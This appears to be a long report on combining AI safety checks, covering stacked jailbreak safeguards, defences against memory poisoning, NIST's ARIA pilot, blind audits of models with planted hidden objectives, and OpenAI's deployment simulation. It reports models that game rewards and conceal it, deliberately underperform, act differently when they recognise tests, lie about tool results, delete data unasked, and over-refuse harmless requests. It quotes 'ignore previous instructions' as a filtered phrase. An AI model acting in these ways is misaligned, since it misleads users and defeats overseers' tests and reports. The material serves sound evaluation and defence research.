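On the first set, the guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3%. The majority vote helped a little, and the other five made no detectable difference. Yet the middle probe had blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when the researchers sent them as plain questions, so a developer who tested it only that way would have thought it very effective.

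The safeguards rank differently on the second set. The guard model let through 19%, hardly better than no safeguard, while the refusal instruction looked best at 7%. These comparisons are approximate because each safeguard was tested on different prompts, but they suggest that the guard and the instruction have different weaknesses and might make a good pair. The researchers assembled four pairs, but not this one. The instruction also did worst on harmless requests.

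When all seven safeguards received the same 800 adversarial prompts, the guard model blocked 786. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none, so they let through the same answers and their correlation was 1.

The seven safeguards together worked little better than the best one alone, a guard model. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against all seven and 3.0% of the time against the guard model alone, a difference too small to count as an improvement. Without the guard model, the other six together reduced attack success to 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. This was a real gain, but smaller than the researchers had predicted. They had expected 47%, based on counting the requests that got past every one of the six when tested separately, rather than on multiplying the safeguards' individual rates. None of the four pairs of safeguards did better than its stronger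 member.

The full stack refused 83% of the 100 harmless requests, compared with the 60% expected from the individual safeguards. It refused 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. The instruction and the majority vote both change what the model processes, so the other safeguards were no longer applied to the same thing. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from another collection.

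On these figures, the other six safeguards were a poor addition to the guard model. They gave no measurable extra protection against the first set of prompts and raised needless refusals from 26% to 83%.

Developers can't use the experiment to predict how a current product would behave, because it used older models with 7 billion parameters, only 100 harmful behaviours and single messages instead of conversations. The researchers repeated it on Llama 2, a model from the same year with stronger safety training. None of the 300 attempted attacks on the full stack succeeded, but the stack also refused every harmless request, compared with half for Llama 2 alone.

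Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filters and probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions. More sensitive settings might have caught more attacks but also led to more refusals.

### Four defences for an agent's memory

If an AI agent remembers earlier conversations, an attacker can plant a false statement in its memory, and the agent may treat it as fact weeks later. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the drawbacks of four defences against this when no attack is taking place.

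Sanitisation blocks messages containing phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Provenance checking blocks text that did not come from the user. Anomaly detection uses a language model to assess each message before the agent stores anything from it. The fourth defence, a reranker, uses a language model to assess whether to trust each memory that the agent retrieves to answer a question.

Bhowmik ran the agent on five long conversations and asked it 255 questions about them, repeating each test three times:

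| Defence | Extra tokens | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | 0% | Nothing |
| Provenance checking | 0% | Nothing |
| Anomaly detection | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 messages |
| Reranker | 3.0% | 169 of 7,650 retrieved memories |
| All four | 4.5% | The same 9 messages, and 101 memories |

The full stack's extra token use was the sum of the extra tokens each defence used alone. No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy, alone or in the stack, although the study was too small to rule out a loss of one or two percentage points. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points with anomaly detection and with the full stack, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit because blocking one message changes which memories the agent forms afterwards, and that alone can shift accuracy by several points. Even with provenance checking, which blocked nothing, accuracy on one conversation differed from the undefended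 run by nine points.

The reranker also has a problem that the average doesn't show. It withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An annotator looked at 50 of the withheld memories, with Bhowmik deciding four unclear cases, and found good reason to distrust only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, though a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases. That may be tolerable when someone asks about a friend's holiday, but in the meal planner the withheld memory could be the daughter's sesame allergy.

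The reranker judged each memory without the question or the message the memory came from. Bhowmik suggests supplying both, which would use more tokens. A false alarm can recur because the reranker judges a memory each time the agent retrieves it.

When the defences were first stacked, the reranker failed on every question because it was designed to access the memory store directly and the other defences were in between. Bhowmik noticed because the program reported errors, and repaired the reranker before the final tests. A fault that produced no error message could have gone unnoticed. In an earlier version of the software, if a defence's language model returned no verdict, the defence treated the message or memory as safe, so a developer could have counted four defences when only three were working.

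The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether the four defences are worth having. Sanitisation and provenance checking had no downside here because there was never anything for them to block. Provenance checking could not have blocked any messages, because the dataset didn't record where they came from.

### Which layers complemented one another

Filtering and circuit breaking worked well together because they blocked different routes to the same knowledge. Filtering kept the model from learning it, and circuit breaking made it harder for the model to use it when someone put it in the prompt. Safety notes complemented filtering in a similar way in the miniature drug world, by dealing with harmful answers that the model could still work out from safe data.

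The false biology documents added little because the filter had already kept the relevant facts out of the model. Removing stories about bad AI systems also added little once the model had plenty of good examples. The problem with most of the seven safeguards around Vicuna was more basic. They stopped very few of the first set of adversarial prompts.

A very simple second layer may be the most reliable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which attackers tried to make a model reveal secrets. A program that searched each reply for the known secrets allowed no leaks in 15,000 attempts, while every other defence eventually failed. Attackers cannot persuade such a program to make an exception, but it needs a complete list of what to block, and no such list exists for bad medical advice.

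Developers can also train a model to suit the filter that will check it. Filters are most likely to make mistakes on replies close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, so *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) proposes training the model to give fewer replies near that boundary. This requires testing the model and filter together, because changes that look good separately can combine badly, as several new reward signals may have done in GPT-4o.

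## Testing one system in several ways

The most direct way to find out whether checks complement one another is to apply several to the same system and compare the problems each one finds. Suppose the start-up finds 20 problems in its meal planner using fixed prompts, and its red team finds 15. If five problems are on both lists, the two tests together found 30, which is 10 more than the fixed prompts found alone.

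The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many problems both tests missed. The red team found a quarter of the 20 problems on the other list. If it also found a quarter of all the problems in the product, there are about 60 in total, and about 30 are still unknown. The true number is probably higher, because problems that are easy to find with one test tend to be easy to find with another.

This calculation requires a list of the problems each test found. NIST recently tested several applications in three ways, but it published risk scores instead of lists. Other researchers have planted a flaw in a model and asked people or AI agents to find it, which makes misses easy to count.

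### NIST's ARIA pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven chatbots. The pilot had three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot discusses a television series without giving away later episodes. In Meal Planner, it suggests food that suits a person's diet, much like the start-up's assistant. In Pathfinder, it helps plan a trip.

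These tasks stand in for more serious risks. In *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), keeping a plot twist secret represents withholding dangerous information, such as details about biological materials. Meal Planner represents the risk that a system works worse for some groups of people, and Pathfinder represents the risk of confident false statements. Using substitutes makes testing safer, but a chatbot that keeps plot twists secret could still reveal dangerous information.

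NIST tested every application at three levels:

- In model testing, a script sent fixed prompts to check that the application could do what its developer claimed.
- In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules, for example by getting it to recommend a forbidden ingredient.
- In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose of their own, such as planning a meal, until they had the information they wanted.

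Seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues. The red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires, so NIST had both a participant's and an annotator's opinion of many conversations.

### How the measurement tree works

NIST combines these opinions in a measurement tree, a diagram in which each number summarises the numbers below it. It first converts all answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. The pilot measured only whether applications were "valid and reliable", one of the qualities in NIST's risk framework.

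For example, in the field test of the TV Spoilers application, annotators answered seven questions about the dialogues, and their average risk score was 3.58. Users' answers to five questions gave a score of 5.00. The field testing score is the average of the two, 4.29. NIST calculated the scores for the other levels in a similar way, except that model testing has no user ratings because no users took part.

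NIST (2025) published these scores for three of the applications, one from each scenario:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

In each case, the overall score equals the highest of the three levels. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) states this rule, listing "maximum" as the method for the top of the tree. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, a set of slides for teams that might take part, includes the same rule in a planned approach.

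Each application got its highest score at a different level of testing. A developer who used only fixed prompts would have seen little risk in Pathfinder, and one who used only field testing would have missed Meal Planner's high score. This is only weak evidence for using all three levels, because if the levels differed only by chance, three applications would still have three different top levels 22% of the time.

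### Different problems, or noise?

The Meal Planner score of 6.30 comes from only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. The variations include a vegetarian, a nut allergy and a guest with coeliac disease. A fault in how the application handled this one meal could therefore raise the whole score. Five of the prompts are written as replies. One begins "Actually, this is what I meant", and another is a complaint that the ingredients don't include cheese. A person would send these replies only after certain answers, but a script sends them whatever the application answered.

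Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores for Meal Planner come from small samples. They offer three explanations for the gap between the results from fixed prompts and users' opinions. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may have trouble with single automated prompts, or the prompts may differ from what people actually ask. Only the first would mean that model testing found a harm that field testing missed. The other two would make 6.30 a poor guide to how the application behaves with its users.

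The annotators also couldn't determine whether an application had broken its rules in 111 of 741 judgements (15%). Of the rest, 29% recorded a violation, compared with 18% in a separate set that NIST calls calibrated. The two sets may cover different dialogues, but a difference this large is a reason not to read much into a half-point gap between two testing levels.

The three levels don't use the same questions either. Annotators answered five questions at every level, about basic functionality, response quality, rule violations, out-of-date information and how useful the dialogue was. Red teaming and field testing add questions about such things as superfluous information, as well as the users' ratings. Averaging only the five shared questions gives a different picture:

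| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

Red teaming now gives the highest score for two applications, and field testing for none.

Some of the extra questions may not measure the applications. The scores for superfluous information were 4.69 for all three applications in red teaming, and 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Three unrelated chatbots are unlikely to be so similar, so the question probably reflected the testing or the annotators' habits. It still raised the scores for red teaming and field testing, but not for model testing.

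The detailed results for TV Spoilers are better evidence that different tests find different problems. In red teaming, the application scored 5.40 for rule violations, its highest score in those tests. Field testers reported no spoilers, but they gave middling ratings for how helpful, complete and satisfying the answers were, which count as 5.00 on the risk scale. Red teaming therefore revealed weak safeguards, and field testing showed that people didn't find the application very useful.

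Annotators who read the field testers' dialogues gave a violation score of 3.26, although the testers had reported no spoilers. The testers may not have recognised spoilers for a series they had never seen. But NIST also counts withholding permitted information as a violation, so the annotators may have been recording excessive caution. The combined score doesn't distinguish revealing spoilers from withholding permitted information, and the two faults need opposite fixes.

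### What a combined score can hide

Taking the maximum makes sense when any one test can reveal a serious problem. Averaging would lower Meal Planner's result from 6.30 to 4.16, because two reassuring results would partly offset a worrying one.

The drawback is that taking the maximum favours tests that err upwards. Suppose an application's true risk is 3 at every level, and each of three tests is independently equally likely to report 2 or 4. The overall score will be 4 unless all three tests err downwards, which happens one time in eight. The average overall score would be 3.75, which overstates the risk even though none of the tests is biased. Adding a fourth test of the same quality would increase the overstatement, so a developer who adds tests could see the score rise while the product stays the same.

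The result can also depend on how scores are combined lower down the tree. NIST used the median, or middle value, to summarise field testers' answers. For TV Spoilers, the five questions scored 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0, which gives a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. If NIST had used the mean at this step, the field testing score would have been 3.46 instead of 4.29, and red teaming, at 3.55, would have had the highest score.

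A single number is also a poor basis for comparing applications. NIST states that comparisons between the three are "not meaningful", because each application did a different task. Scores of 6.30 for meals and 2.88 for travel don't show that the travel planner is safer. Greenberg and colleagues don't yet include uncertainty in their trees, and they leave formal validation of the scores to future work. They recommend using the trees to describe an application's weaknesses, which readers can find in the lower branches.

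NIST could test for noise by repeating each level with different people and new prompts. If two red teams scored the same application 3.4 and 3.5, while its field-testing score was 4.3, the difference between red teaming and field testing would be more convincing. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) write in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that annotating all three levels the same way should bring out the differences between them. NIST could also use these annotations to list distinct faults and record which levels revealed each one. It published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026, so other organisations may be able to run larger versions.

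### Looking for a planted flaw

In a blind auditing experiment, researchers train a model to misbehave in a particular way and ask auditors to find the problem without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know the answer, they can tell when an audit has failed, which they can't do with an ordinary product.

Marks and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to rank methods, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. In another experiment from 2025, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

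Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as necessary. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained 56 models, four for each behaviour, by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess.

The agent could always chat with the model. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set-up. The table shows some of the results:

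| Extra tool | How it works | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The agent has the model continue a reply whose first words are already written | 51.6% |
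| Petri | The agent reads conversations from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes varied prompts and returns all the results to the agent. It made a large difference. Without it, text completion, user sampling and prefilling succeeded in about 35% of audits, the same as chat alone. In two thirds of the audits where the agent had text completion without the helper, it never used the tool.

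Some tools uncovered behaviours that others almost always missed. One group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely revealed this, and tools for examining the models' internal activity didn't help. In user sampling, the models had to write a user's message, and they often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This gave the agent something to investigate. With user sampling and a helper, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

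### When another tool makes an audit worse

The results for Petri show both the benefit and the danger of an extra method. Each behaviour had 64 audits per set-up, 16 for each of its four models:

| Planted behaviour | Chat alone | Chat and Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholds information that could help someone harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |

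Petri's conversations helped the agent notice undue agreement, which chat often missed. But the agent became worse at finding the animal welfare behaviour, even though it could still chat with the model as before. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so they often led the agent to investigate the wrong behaviours.

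Honesty steering did harm in a similar way. It often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads.

An organisation could avoid some of this interference by running separate audits and combining the findings. If audits succeed independently and the four models are equally hard, one audit with chat and one with Petri would find the undue agreement 74% of the time, compared with 46% for two audits with chat. Comparing equal numbers of audits is fairer because repeating the same method also finds more. For the animal welfare behaviour, two audits with chat would do slightly better than one of each, at over 99% compared with 97%.

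The researchers added only one tool at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how many an auditor should have. The agent was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might be less easily distracted. The success rate doesn't include false alarms, so an agent that made nine wrong guesses and one right one counted as a success, even though a developer would have to investigate all ten.

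The benefit also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Text completion with a helper reached a success rate of 87% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. It is unclear which kind of training produces models more like those that acquire a fault by accident. Planted faults may be easier to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves distinctive traces.

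### People auditing with and without AI

An auditing agent can also work alongside a person. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 university students to find faults in a shopping assistant, such as unsafe recommendations or invented product details. Most had no red-teaming experience. Each student worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it, and about half had the help first.

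In the assisted condition, one AI agent suggested attacks. For example, it proposed asking which supplements could replace diabetes medication that a mother couldn't afford. A second agent, the detector, read the finished conversation and flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report. The students could reject or change anything the agents produced.

| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
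| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attacks | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Different attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Different types of failure per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The success rate rose for 30 students and fell for six. The other 35 had no successful attacks in either condition.

AI help let each student try a wider range of strategies, but it didn't widen the range covered by the group. Students in both conditions collectively found all eight types of failure and used every attack strategy at least once. The small rise in failure types per student was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. So there is no sign that people working with AI found types of failure that people working alone could not. However, the comparison is only by type, and two failures of the same type, such as unsafe recommendations, can be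 quite different faults. It doesn't show how many of the 11 failures found without help were also among the 51 found with it.

The higher success rate is also less certain than it looks, because the students judged whether their own attacks had succeeded. The detector may have helped them notice real failures, or led them to count harmless replies as failures. Even the attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded more often in the assisted condition (12.9%) than without help (4.4%). The students may have learned from the suggested attacks, but they also saw the detector's output when they judged the results.

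The detector flagged 275 of the 310 assisted turns. At most 51 of these counted as successful attacks, so by the students' judgement more than 80% of its flags were false alarms. Yet when it flagged a turn, students chose the same failure category as the detector 96% of the time. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said that reports written without help felt more like their own, and that with AI they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

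This matters for any toolbox that has a person review an AI system's findings. If the reviewer usually copies the AI's label, the two checks will share many of the same mistakes. The detector and the shopping assistant also both ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so they may have shared some blind spots.

Park and colleagues suggest that experts should judge whether each attack succeeded without knowing which condition the conversation came from. That would show whether a higher success rate came from better attacks or more generous marking. Reviewers could also record their verdict before seeing the detector's, so that developers can count the failures that only the reviewers noticed.

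## Checking predictions against real use

If a new chatbot gives 10 bad answers in a safety test where its predecessor gave 20, its developer expects users to get fewer bad answers too. After release, the developer can check that prediction against real use. OpenAI has made such comparisons for several versions of ChatGPT, and the digital bank Nubank has made them for its customer-service agents.

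### Why tests before release can mislead

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons why a model may behave differently in use than in tests. Tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include. Their prompts are also unusually hard, because developers collect the ones that made earlier models fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on that model's safety tests, warns that error rates on such prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". A model could improve on these prompts and get worse at something more common.

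The remaining reason is that models can often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judge where each came from. It classed about 99% to 100% of the test records as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests to save the answer in a file called "solution.py" gave the tests away.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen in 62% to 76% of cases in tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating or scheming, compared with 0.12% in real use. OpenAI says models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such tests.

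### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's alternative, deployment simulation, uses conversations that people have already had with an older model. It has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
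4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, settle the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The start-up with the meal planner could do this before switching to another language model. It would cut off last month's chats at messages like "What about Thursday?", have the new model reply, and check whether the reply still accounted for the sesame allergy mentioned ten messages earlier.

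Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI grader checked them for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. The sample left out business customers, people who had not let OpenAI use their data, conversations with attached files, and "temporary" chats, which people may well choose for sensitive subjects.

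Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome, and the others are reconstructions. The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered a second set the day before anyone looked at the results.

### Which forecasts were right

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
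|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or found | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Stating invented facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

(In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something.)

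The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Calculator hacking also rose about threefold, but the simulation missed this rise and forecast a rate 21 times too low. It also missed the increase in replies that encourage emotional dependence.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with the difficult prompts that OpenAI already used before releases. When the rate of a type of harmful content changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of 0%, so the prompts gave no prediction. Without those three cases, the simulation was correct in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven.

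For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation's predictions were right eight times and the prompts' predictions nine times. Some of these changes were tiny and may have been due to chance, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot.

The two methods often made the same mistakes. When they predicted the same direction, they were right in 14 of 19 cases (74%). The simulation alone was right in 20 of 27 (also 74%), so agreement between the methods was no reason for extra confidence. Both use prompts from earlier ChatGPT conversations, which may partly explain the shared mistakes.

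Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, while using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

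The researchers had registered a formal test of their prediction that the simulation would beat the assumption that every rate stays the same. The test did not support this (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would normally count as evidence of an improvement). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, made up of eight of the 11 where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold but only three of the nine where it changed less.

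The simulation estimated exact rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, though the corrections made their own method look worse.

### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations with users. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the observed rates, but this one did not. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how its tools worked, and less from changes in what users asked. If the simulation had copied the product perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

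OpenAI has kept changing the simulation since, which makes its record harder to judge. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says these changes prevented it from fairly checking its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. The card also reports a more encouraging result from the company's own programmers. A simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and monitoring inside OpenAI then recorded an increase of similar size.

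A forecast can match the rate measured after release even when the grading is wrong. The same AI grader counts misbehaviour before and after release, so if it misses a subtle kind of hateful reply, both rates will be too low. For some categories, the grading also depends on what the model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. A lower rate of detected deception could therefore mean that a model deceives people less or that its reasoning contains less evidence of deception.

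### Rare harms and the case of calculator hacking

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of the method at about one case in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including one, whereas a red team can write the dangerous request directly. Old conversations also lack the requests people will make only when a model has new abilities. For these reasons, OpenAI calls the simulation "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial testing.

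Statistical extrapolation may help predict some rare harms. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that estimates how likely a model is to misbehave on each prompt in a small set, then uses the pattern among the riskiest prompts to predict the risk from the worst prompt in a much larger set. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were typically within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is a wide margin, and the small set must resemble what users will ask.

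Calculator hacking shows how an open-ended search can add to fixed tests. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody could have written a test for it without first imagining it. Williams and colleagues later found it by running their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1. If they had done so before the release, OpenAI could have measured the behaviour and tried to correct it.

This is one success, and it involved a common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. The simulation was also much better for discovering calculator hacking than for predicting how often it would later occur. A developer could reasonably use the audit to decide what to test for, and other measurements to decide how serious the problem is.

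Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons. Public chats therefore give outside auditors only a weak check.

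### Simulated customers at Nubank

Deployment simulation regenerates only one reply per conversation. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that simulates the whole conversation. For example, a language model plays a Nubank customer whose card hasn't arrived and reacts to each answer from the bank's AI agent. When the agent tries to order a replacement, the simulator returns an invented result, so no real account is affected.

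The simulation revealed failed calls to the bank's tools and a server set-up that lacked the software to read such calls. It also showed when a revision made the agent worse. The first version of a new card agent failed a test for needless transfers to human staff in 22% of simulated conversations. Three of the next four versions failed more often, in 29% to 34% of conversations, and the last failed in 16%. Nubank learned this without trying those three versions on customers.

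The bank then ran an A/B test, giving some customers the old agent and others the new one. With the new agent, the share of customers who completed their business without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher, and a customer satisfaction score was 36.7 points higher. The test doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the simulation, because the old agent handled fewer kinds of request and Nubank didn't test a new agent developed without simulated customers.

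Simulation also helped the team narrow the candidates for a second live test. They tried 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations and picked an open-weight model, Qwen3.5. Its one obvious weakness was that it failed an information retrieval test in 35% of conversations, compared with 2% for the existing model. Engineers reduced these failures by revising the prompt. In the live test, the share of customers who managed without a human rose by another 8.8 percentage points, with no detectable change in satisfaction.

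Live testing was still necessary because the simulated tools couldn't show whether the bank's real systems would work, how long customers would wait, or what side effects an action would have. The simulated customers also wrote more than real ones, typically 111 words over six messages compared with 19 words over three. An agent that needs a lot of detail could therefore do well in simulation but fail with a customer who types only "where's my card".

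The simulation ranked the best and worst of four earlier versions of the agent correctly but swapped the middle two. A simpler simulator, which used a language model as the customer but involved less scenario planning, ranked the best version last. Developers therefore need to check a simulator against real results before using it to choose what customers see.

### Who gives feedback

Ratings and complaints come from real use, but they cover only a small part of it. *UXBench* (2026) reports 65 clicks on the "dislike" button in 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, or 0.16%. In the same sessions, users repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 software developers who used a chat assistant for nine weeks and rated only 0.6% of its replies.

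Users who rate replies may not be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three quarters of ratings for Anthropic's Claude in October and November 2024 were positive. It warns against comparing frequencies in rated conversations with those in general use, because users choose whether to rate replies.

Developers can get wider coverage by analysing users' follow-up messages. In the study of software developers, 67% of conversations had more than one user message and so could be analysed this way. But a user may repeat a request because the first answer was bad, because the question was unclear, or because the chatbot rightly refused to help. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines such explanations and concludes that these reactions reveal a lot about users but are noisy training data.

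A thumbs-down button may be especially poorly suited to reporting serious harms. In interviews for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the button for unhelpful answers. When they imagined a potentially harmful answer, some looked instead for a way to report the problem or contact support. Some assumed the button only recorded a vote. Adding a flag next to the button confused some people, who didn't see how the two differed.

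### Harms that users don't report

The number of reports about a harm depends on three things:

reports = harmful cases × share that users notice × share of those that they report

Suppose one fault affects 1,000 people, half of whom notice it, and another affects 10,000, of whom 1% notice. If 2% of those who notice send a report, the company receives ten reports about the first fault and two about the second, even though the second affects ten times as many people. Reports can also rise just because the company has made the report button easier to find.

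*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search for problems that users hadn't reported. AI judges at OpenAI searched for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then looked for a cause in ChatGPT's replies. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. Users seemed unable to notice some of the faults.

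Checking conversations in which the user's mood worsened is useful for finding examples of violations but would miss many of them. If mood worsened in 5% of conversations, and those conversations were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would contain only about a tenth of all violations. This method would also miss dangerous answers that pleased the user.

The person harmed may also be someone other than the user. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry, and in another it polished a plea for a gift card that may have been part of a scam. The judges found these conversations because the users sounded distressed, not because anyone had heard from the people who might have been harmed.

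Some harm becomes visible only when a user describes it. One person asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet program to delete certain data, but the request was ambiguous and the program deleted entire rows. The conversation contained no sign of the damage until the user ran the program and complained that all the data was gone.

OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users flagged a factual error. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but it made only slightly fewer errors overall. The test leaves out false statements that users believed, since they had no reason to flag them.

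Ratings are riskier as a target for training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses heart emojis from users as a reward, partly because they correlate with users returning to the chatbot. But people can love an answer that is bad for them, and OpenAI's use of ratings in training may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

### What monitoring and live tests can establish

An A/B test can reveal harm that no individual user would notice, as long as the company measures it. Nubank measured satisfaction and whether customers needed a human, so a polite agent that gave wrong information could have scored well. If half of the 27,800 cases in the first comparison went to the new agent, a fault that harms one customer in 10,000 would probably have appeared only once or twice.

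Monitoring is harder to interpret without a comparison group. If harmful replies become rarer in the month after a company adds a filter, the filter may be working, or students may have gone on holiday and stopped asking certain questions. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under the same model than between models. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions after release.

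Switching the filter off for a random group of users would show whether it prevents harm that the other safeguards miss, but it could expose those users to harm. A safer method is to run every safeguard on every conversation, even when another has already blocked the reply, and count what each one catches that the others miss. The company would still need user reports, outside researchers or a human review of random conversations to find harm that all the safeguards miss.

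## Case reports: failures that passed several checks

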